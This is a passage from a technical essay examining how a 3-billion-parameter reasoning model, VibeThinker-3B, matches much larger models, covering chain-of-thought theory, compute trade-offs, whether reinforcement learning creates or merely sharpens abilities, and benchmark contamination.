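The other half of the hypothesis requires a small model to carry out long computations. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do per token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve some simple problems in general, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. But each token it writes before answering can carry an intermediate result forward to the next step.

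How much intermediate steps help depends on how their number grows with the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that logarithmic growth adds little. With linear growth, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. With polynomial growth, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with *T* steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can.

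Both proofs let some part of the network grow slowly with the problem. Li and Wang (2025) remove that requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if its context window (the text it can read at once) is long enough to hold the machine's memory. Their construction treats the window as a queue. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token and writes an updated one at the end, so it cycles repeatedly through the whole memory. This is slow, since simulating a machine that runs for 1,000 steps with 100 memory cells would take on the order of 100,000 tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) compares such constructions by the tokens and window length they need.

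Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that these results don't apply to real models, which have fixed context windows. They argue that what a deployed model can compute depends on what the surrounding software does when the window fills up. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory, however long the input. The objection matters for open-ended work, but less for the AIME, whose problems and solutions usually fit in a window of 64,000 tokens.

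A more serious limitation is that the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them or that the computation would finish in a reasonable time. Li and Wang point out that a fixed transformer could run Levin's universal search, a method that in effect tries every possible program and is, up to a constant factor, as fast as the best one. Such a model would need no mathematical knowledge, but the constant is so large that it would never finish an AIME problem. A model that has stored useful theorems and techniques can skip most of that search, so stored knowledge reduces the number of tokens needed even in pure mathematics. The theory does not quantify how many tokens a given amount of knowledge saves.

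A looped model runs the same layers several times before producing each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A 12-layer model got every sum right and a one-layer model got essentially none. One layer run 12 times scored 99.6% with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters. In language models of up to a billion parameters, looping also recovered more of the full-sized model's performance on reasoning tasks than on memorisation.

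In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. In controlled tests, looping left storage at about 2 bits per parameter but made the models much better at combining the facts they had stored. This is the clearest experimental support for separating reasoning from knowledge, because reasoning improved while storage and the number of parameters stayed the same. The effect is modest, though. The looped models matched ordinary ones two to three times larger, while Xu and colleagues claim a match with models hundreds of times larger.

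### Trading tokens for parameters

VibeThinker-3B buys its extra computation with long answers. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of generating a token at two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. If a 3-billion-parameter model writes 40,000 tokens, the cost is

$$2\times(3\times10^{9})\times40{,}000=2.4\times10^{14}\ \text{operations}$$

DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. It reaches the same total after about 3,200 tokens.

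The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and this omission is large for long answers. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide. Attention takes about four operations per layer, per unit of width, for each earlier token, or about 295,000 operations per earlier token across the whole model. In a 40,000-token answer, a new token has 20,000 tokens before it on average, so attention adds 5.9 billion operations to the 6 billion from the parameters. The small model's answer therefore requires about twice as much computation as the rule gives, roughly as much as 6,000 of DeepSeek's tokens.

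The small model's long answers can make up for its size in this comparison only if the large model writes shorter ones. Xu and colleagues don't report the length of either model's answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 can also write a long chain of thought. If both write 40,000 tokens, the large model does about 12 times as much computation through its parameters. Writing long answers helps to explain how a 3-billion-parameter model can solve olympiad-style problems at all, but it is unknown whether it also explains the tie with DeepSeek.

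The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that rival models have 200 to 333 times as many total parameters as VibeThinker-3B. But DeepSeek V3.2 has only about 12 times as many active parameters, the ones used to process each token. Matching it in mathematics is still impressive, but DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't use hundreds of times the computation.

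For stored knowledge, total parameters are a better measure than active parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model with the same total, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy among mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters explained 41%. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) likewise concludes that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. So the larger model compared with VibeThinker-3B has perhaps 200 times its storage but a much smaller advantage in computation, and this difference alone would produce a wider gap on knowledge than on reasoning. The active count somewhat understates the larger model's resources for reasoning, since a long answer may draw on most of the experts.

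### The gap on GPQA-Diamond

Xu and colleagues attribute VibeThinker-3B's lower score on GPQA-Diamond, 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2's, to a shortage of stored knowledge. But Qwen3.5-4B, a generalist with a third more parameters, scores six points higher than VibeThinker-3B. On Li's factual questions, that many extra parameters would add about two points. This suggests that size accounts for a small part of Qwen's lead, though the estimate is rough because GPQA-Diamond is a different test.

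Other scores that Xu and colleagues collected make size look even less important. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scores 81.9%, level with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 and slightly above the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 81.1%. SmolLM3 scores 41.7%, which differs by 28 points from the score of VibeThinker-3B, although both have 3 billion parameters. These results would be unlikely if the number of parameters largely determined the scores.

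This is probably partly because GPQA-Diamond measures more than recall. Many of its questions require a calculation or a chain of deductions, and a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. For example, the score rose by more than 23 points between Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B and VibeThinker-3B, while doubling a model's size would add only about five points on Li's questions. Most of the improvement must have come from the new base model and the new training.

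The training text probably matters too. VibeThinker-3B's base model was trained heavily on code, so scientific facts may have appeared less often in its training data than in a general model's. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model of a given size stores less knowledge when facts appear fewer times in training. The gap between VibeThinker-3B and Qwen3.5-4B could therefore be a real gap in knowledge that comes from the training text rather than from too few parameters.

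The programming scores are a problem for the reasoning half of the hypothesis. OJBench requires little general knowledge, so VibeThinker-3B should come close to the large models there. Instead it trails about as far as it does in science:

| VibeThinker-3B's deficit, in points | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| to DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| to Kimi K2.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| to GLM-5 | 16.4 | 15.8 |

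A defender of the hypothesis could reply that difficult contest problems require rarely used algorithms, which a model has to know before it can apply them. The defender may well be right, but then even contest programming mixes reasoning with knowledge, and the hypothesis needs a way to tell in advance which tasks depend mainly on which. Otherwise any task that a small model does badly on can be reclassified afterwards as a test of knowledge.

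### Whether tools can replace stored knowledge

One objection to this view is that a model that only reasons would be of little use for real work, because problems outside competitions rarely come with everything needed to solve them. For example, if someone staying at 3,000 metres asks how long to boil dried beans, the answer is longer than the packet says, because water boils there at about 90°C. The question doesn't mention air pressure, and a model that hasn't learned the link between altitude and boiling point has nothing to prompt a search for it. A model also needs knowledge to choose search terms and recognise a bad source.

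The usual reply is that the model can look facts up. It needs some outside source, because longer reasoning does little to supply them. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's tests, turning on a chain of thought raised factual accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. Tools can also supply computation. Cui and colleagues note that if the software around a transformer can run Python programs, the whole system can compute anything computable. This shows that tools are powerful, but because it holds even for a useless transformer, it doesn't establish how large a network must be to use them well.

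Looking facts up takes a small model relatively little computation. A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10¹³ operations, excluding attention, to read ten retrieved pages of 1,000 tokens each, which is about what DeepSeek V3.2 uses for 800 tokens. The main dispute is over how much knowledge a model must already hold to search sensibly, which Li's results partly address. Accuracy rose by only about 7 points for each tenfold increase in model size on the best-known facts, compared with about 30 points on moderately obscure ones. If the knowledge that guides a search is mostly common, such as the link between altitude and boiling point, a small model could plausibly hold it and look up the rest. But Li tested recall, and a model that can state a common fact when asked may still fail to use it when it is relevant.

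VibeThinker-3B can't settle the question, because Weibo did not train it to call tools. Other developers have trained small models specifically to search.

### An experiment that varies size

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to change only the size of a model. Comparing VibeThinker-1.5B with VibeThinker-3B doesn't do this, because Weibo also changed the base model, the data and the training method. A better test would start from a single family of base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Weibo could train all six on the same example answers and reinforcement-learning problems.

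The reasoning test should supply every fact and theorem that each solution requires, and its problems should be hard enough that the largest model still fails many of them. On a test like the AIME, where the best models score about 95%, the curve would flatten at the top whether or not the hypothesis was true. For the knowledge test, researchers should choose short factual questions by how often each fact occurs in the training text, rather than by which models can answer them, to avoid the bias in Li's selection. They could then repeat the reasoning test without the supplied facts.

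The hypothesis predicts that reasoning scores will level off after a few billion parameters, while factual scores will keep rising with every tenfold increase in parameters. If reasoning scores kept rising just as steeply, that would be strong evidence against it. The experiment should also control for answer length. Saunshi and colleagues compared looped models both with models that had equal parameters and with models that did equal computation, and the same comparisons would work here. If a 3-billion-parameter model matches a 32-billion-parameter one only when it writes ten times as many tokens, then reasoning does need either more parameters or more tokens in their place, and the experiment will have measured how many more tokens.

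A smaller version of the experiment could train models of under a billion parameters from scratch on a mixture of invented biographies and procedurally generated mathematics problems. Researchers could add experts while holding the active parameters constant, or add loops while holding the total constant. If the view is correct, adding experts should mainly improve recall of the biographies, and adding loops should mainly improve performance on the mathematics. Because a program would generate all the training data, the researchers would know exactly how often each fact appeared in it, which nobody outside Alibaba can know for VibeThinker-3B's base model.

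## The view that training brings out abilities the model already had

One view is that most of a small model's reasoning ability is present before reward-based training begins. On this view, pretraining leaves the base model able to solve many hard problems occasionally, reinforcement learning makes it solve them regularly, and distillation from larger models adds much of the remaining ability. If so, VibeThinker-3B's match with DeepSeek V3.2 is due more to Alibaba's pretraining and the example answers written by other models than to reinforcement learning.

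Training can bring out an ability that the model shows only rarely. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, which is its pass@64. If training raises the 5% to 80%, pass@1 goes up sixteenfold, but pass@64 can rise by only about four points. Pass@1 can therefore rise a lot without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

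Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts, and training increases that rate to 75% on eight of them and reduces it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 80%.

GRPO makes this outcome likely because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts per problem, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives at least one success in about 34% of groups, while a 0.1% chance gives one in only about 0.8%. Weibo also left out problems that the starting checkpoint never solved, so its reinforcement learning used only problems the model could already solve at least occasionally.

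### Pass@k before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this view by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. With one attempt, the trained models did better on all six mathematics tests, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

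Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves, and their results show how the gap develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. All scores are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
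|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than four points. This looks like ordinary overfitting to a small set of problems. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, and pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. These figures are good evidence that this kind of training makes few new problems solvable, but weaker evidence that it must make many others unsolvable.

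The lists of solved problems suggest the same thing. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, a programming model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and only one of the 20 was new.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new, even for problems the base model could already solve. They measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They conclude that the base model could already have written these answers.

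The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual step, a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even if it contains a step the base model would almost never take.

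### The loss of entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

If two next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, and if one has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, it is 0.20. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy because it keeps adding probability to answers that already succeed fairly often. This raises pass@1, but it also makes the attempts more alike, so 64 of them cover fewer approaches than 64 varied attempts would, which limits pass@k.

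The trained model's lost variety, or lower entropy, explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the model's temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model draws a token. At a temperature of 0.6, a 90–10 split between two tokens becomes about 97.5–2.5, while at 0.9 it becomes about 92–8. They raised the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

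Two other adjustments did not close the gap. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k a little. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's variety. Weibo addresses the same problem before reinforcement learning, by choosing fine-tuning checkpoints according to their pass@k.

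### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, the rewards might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several kinds of bad reward. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only the answer's format by 13.8.

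The gain from random rewards is surprising because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards push any given answer up as often as down, and the pushes should cancel on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.10 has an upper limit of 0.12, but a token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, so clipping never restricts its increase. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does often.

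The common behaviour happened to be useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model often writes Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more often right when it writes code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of the researchers, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code in their reasoning from about 65% to over 90%.

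Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards, presents the clipping explanation alongside two competing ones, that Qwen had already seen the test problems and that stronger models gain more from such training regardless of family. Some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise treats the effect of clipping under random rewards as mainly a change in entropy, which can lead a model to settle on poor answers as well as good ones.

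In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that how a model responded to training depended on the starting model and the prompt as well as the reward. Two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with random rewards. When the "problem" was a string of random tokens, putting a mathematics instruction in front of it sharply changed the result. This suggests that the prompt draws out a useful behaviour and some random updates then reinforce it.

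The way researchers measured the starting point also makes the gains look larger than they should. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in the random-reward experiments, but other researchers have measured it at 63.6%. From that higher start, random rewards would have added about seven points and correct rewards about 15. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that changing only the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

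Experiments without random rewards also suggest that training brings out abilities the model already had. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and separately on 5,000 chat prompts scored by a learned reward model that was never given a correct answer. The MATH-500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the mathematics problems and to 79.2% with the chat prompts. Training on mathematics also raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. The model could hardly have learned to program from mathematics problems, so it must already have had most of that programming ability.

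None of these results reaches VibeThinker-3B's level. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Clipping is also unlikely to explain Weibo's results, because it has an effect only when the model has changed since it wrote the answers, and Weibo kept its training on-policy.

### How little information a reward carries

The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), gives a theoretical reason to expect modest changes from reinforcement learning. The update from one attempt is the gradient of the answer's log probability multiplied by the advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Whatever the update reveals about which answers are correct must therefore come through the advantage *A*:

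$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

Here *G* is the update, *R* is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An attempt marked only right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. When the model succeeds 5% of the time, each attempt supplies about 0.29 bits.

These totals are small. R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's R1 trained by reinforcement learning without example answers, made 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each comes to about two-thirds of a megabyte. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of an example can typically carry up to about one bit. A single 5,000-token chain of thought from Weibo's fine-tuning data could therefore convey as much information as 5,000 rewarded attempts, although much of it would concern wording and layout rather than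 mathematics.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle for this reason, but several researchers think the argument proves less than it seems to. *sft v rl* (2025) recounts Rishabh Agarwal's objection that a one-in-a-million success should change a model more than a one-in-ten success. The first carries about 20 bits by the usual measure of surprise, and the second about three, but one-in-a-million successes are so rare that the average per attempt is tiny. Susan Zhang points out that the limit comes from giving one reward per answer, and that rewards for intermediate steps would carry more information. Thinking Machines also restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

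A small amount of information from the checker does not rule out a new ability, because it does not limit how much the model can build from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate. It learned Go from the results of games against itself, with help from a search procedure, and became stronger than any human player.

### Training thirteen parameters

If rewards carry so little information, a very small change to the network should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition. For each large matrix *W* in the network, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines trained such a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits.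 It did as well as a model in which every parameter could change.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix according to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many parts of the network can share them. With 13 such numbers, the update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The attributes of each invented person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies take 46.6 bits, so an update of this size could store those of four people.

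Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters reached 83%. But their results table lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If the table is right, training 13 parameters with GRPO added under four points rather than 15.

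The broader results are more convincing. This table shows average scores over six mathematics tests, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 billion | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

For the larger model, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. For the smaller model, training 16 produced less than a third, and it took 252 to reach 80%. Llama models needed updates about ten times larger than Qwen models did for the same performance.

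A 26-byte update can't contain a method for solving competition problems, so the method must already be in the frozen network. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. This would also fit the fact that smaller models need larger updates, if they have less existing ability to bring out.

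This evidence comes from models much weaker than VibeThinker-3B. Even with every parameter trained, the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 15% of the 2024 AIME, while VibeThinker-3B scores over 90% on later editions. Training a few hundred parameters can reproduce the effect of a short course of reinforcement learning, but the information argument suggests it couldn't reproduce the effect of Weibo's entire pipeline, because much of that pipeline is supervised fine-tuning.

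### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

Distillation can teach a small model steps that it would never have produced by chance, because training raises the probability of the steps in the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues compared both kinds of training on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version trained with reinforcement learning showed the usual crossover, but DeepSeek's distilled version, trained on R1's answers, scored well above the base model at every number of attempts.

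DeepSeek had made a similar comparison in its R1 report, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The version trained to imitate R1's answers clearly outscored the version trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. Imitation is therefore the better choice for a developer with access to a strong teacher model. The result doesn't show that imitation is better overall, because DeepSeek first had to train R1, and much of that training was reinforcement learning.

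Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate R1's answers raised its score on the 2024 AIME by about 22 points, and DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning added about 14 more. These figures only roughly separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, because different teams measured the scores and part of the first gain came from learning to answer in the expected form.

No such split is possible for VibeThinker-3B without a score for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. But Xu and colleagues trained it so heavily on the teachers' solutions before reinforcement learning that those solutions probably contributed a lot. If the unnamed teachers were about as good as DeepSeek V3.2, learning from them explains much of why VibeThinker-3B ties with that much larger model on the AIME.

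Even then, the small model's performance would be real, because its 3 billion parameters must still carry out the borrowed methods correctly over thousands of tokens to solve each new AIME problem. Under the compression hypothesis, a small model has room for these methods and can carry them out. That hypothesis conflicts with this view only over the source of the methods, which on this view reinforcement learning did not create.

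### Evidence that training adds abilities

One reason to doubt the pass@k results is that they include lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Suppose a base model can't solve a problem but guesses the right answer on 1% of its attempts. Its pass@256 is 92%. A trained model that solves the problem on 20% of its attempts scores almost 100%, so the two look nearly equal.

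*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. In the example, the base model would score 0%. The paper concludes that RLVR does promote correct reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. This is plausible, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning and so is rewarded more often. However, the metric relies on a judge to check the reasoning, and at large *k* even a judge that rarely passes a bad solution will accept some guesses.

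Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was only guessing. They removed AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest of those. The base model had answered seven of these hardest problems correctly at least once. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. They also found the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' lead in mathematics, but it can't account for all of it.

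A deeper objection is that making existing steps more reliable can itself create an ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time, and training raises this to 95%. On a ten-step problem, its success rate rises from 0.1% to 60%. A thousand attempts by the untrained model would probably have included a success, so this counts as making a rare answer common. On a 30-step problem, the rate rises from one in a billion to 21%. In practice, nobody would sample the untrained model often enough to see it succeed, so the trained model can effectively do something new. It could gain this ability without practising on 30-step problems if it learned the steps on shorter ones.

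Longer and more varied training may produce this kind of gain. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, and added logic puzzles and other tasks to the mathematics and code. Nvidia reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were clearest where the starting model was weak. If that pattern is general, Yue and colleagues' results may reflect short training on mathematics that Qwen models already knew well. But ProRL's starting model had learned from R1's answers, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do without a teacher model.

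Some results from 2026 also count against the crossover, though less clearly. Yin and colleagues found that their trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base beat the base model on three years of AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. That may be too few to reveal a crossover, which often appears at hundreds of attempts. On MATH-500, training on mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% and correct but badly formatted answers from 1.8% to 0.6%, so the improvement was mostly in reasoning.

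Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted problems the base model can't solve. They sampled many attempts to find the limit of the model's ability, gave it guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' and 10.3 points higher than ordinary RLVR's. Ordinary RLVR therefore scored half a point below the base models, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Combining teacher guidance with reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve, but the new methods come from the teacher.

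### How to tell sharpening from new ability

An experiment to settle the dispute would need a task that can't have appeared in the base model's pretraining data and can't be solved by guessing. Researchers could invent a small formal language, generate problems in it that take from 2 to 40 steps, and check every step with a program. They would then find the problem length at which the base model fails all of, say, 10,000 attempts. Zero successes would put its true success rate at that length below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

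Several copies of the model would then train only on problems shorter than that:

- One would learn by reinforcement learning with correct rewards, and another with random rewards.
- One would imitate the base model's own correct solutions, which can sharpen existing behaviour but gives no further chance to explore.
- One would imitate a teacher's solutions.

If the copy trained with correct rewards solved half of the long problems, and the copies trained on random rewards or on the base model's own solutions still failed, reinforcement learning would have produced an ability that sampling could not find in the base model. If training on the base model's own solutions worked just as well, sharpening would be enough to explain the gain. If only the copy trained on the teacher's outputs succeeded, the new ability would have come from distillation.

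Weibo could test how much reinforcement learning widened the range of problems VibeThinker-3B can solve, using models it presumably still has. It could score the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the checkpoints from reinforcement learning on the same problems, each with one attempt per problem and with several hundred. Hard programming problems such as OJBench's would suit this test better than the AIME, since guesses rarely pass their tests. If the fine-tuned model already solves nearly all the problems that the final model solves, but less often, then reinforcement learning would have made the model more reliable, and its range would have come from the base model and the teachers' answers. Running the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B without any teacher's answers would show how much rewards alone can improve a model of this size.

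## The view that the tests overstate the match

Sceptics question the assumption, shared by both previous views, that VibeThinker-3B matches far larger models. They suspect that models score well on public tests partly because the problems were in their training data. They also argue that the AIME has too few problems to measure small differences between models, and that strong models now score too high on it for large differences to show.

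### Reciting problems from their opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of memorisation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models only the first part of a test problem and let them continue the text. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors. The number 2²⁴ can't be inferred from the opening words, so the Qwen model had almost certainly seen the problem before.

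The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60% of it, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection of problems, the figures were 2% and 1%. The Qwen model could not recite the 2025 problems because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before anyone had published them.

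These figures probably understate the contamination, because a model trained on a problem a few times may solve it more easily without being able to recite it exactly. But the recitation test can also overstate contamination when little text is left to complete. The Qwen model exactly completed 17% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of each, although it can't have been trained on any of them.

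Memorisation of this kind can make training look more effective than it is. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many published models under the same conditions. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, ten points above the starting model, but 7.8% on the 2025 AIME, about a point below it. Oat-Zero, another version of the same model, gained seven points on the 2024 exam and almost nothing on the 2025 exam. The gains appeared only on the exam that the starting model had partly memorised. The 2025 exam may also have been too hard for these models to show much improvement, since every version scored around 10% or less.

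### Training on problems that can't have leaked

Wu and colleagues next wrote a program that randomly generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. In the usual chat format, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on these problems fell gradually as the number of steps grew. A model that calculates each step with some chance of error would show this pattern.

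They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five steps each and tested it on 300 others, and did the same with ten steps. The answers often run to many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers alone would almost never pay out. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, they used

$$r = 1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. One of their problems has the answer 8586.0004, to four places. An answer of 8586.5 earns about 0.75, and an answer of 8600 earns about 0.5.

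With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when wrong answers earned the reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from recalling memorised answers.

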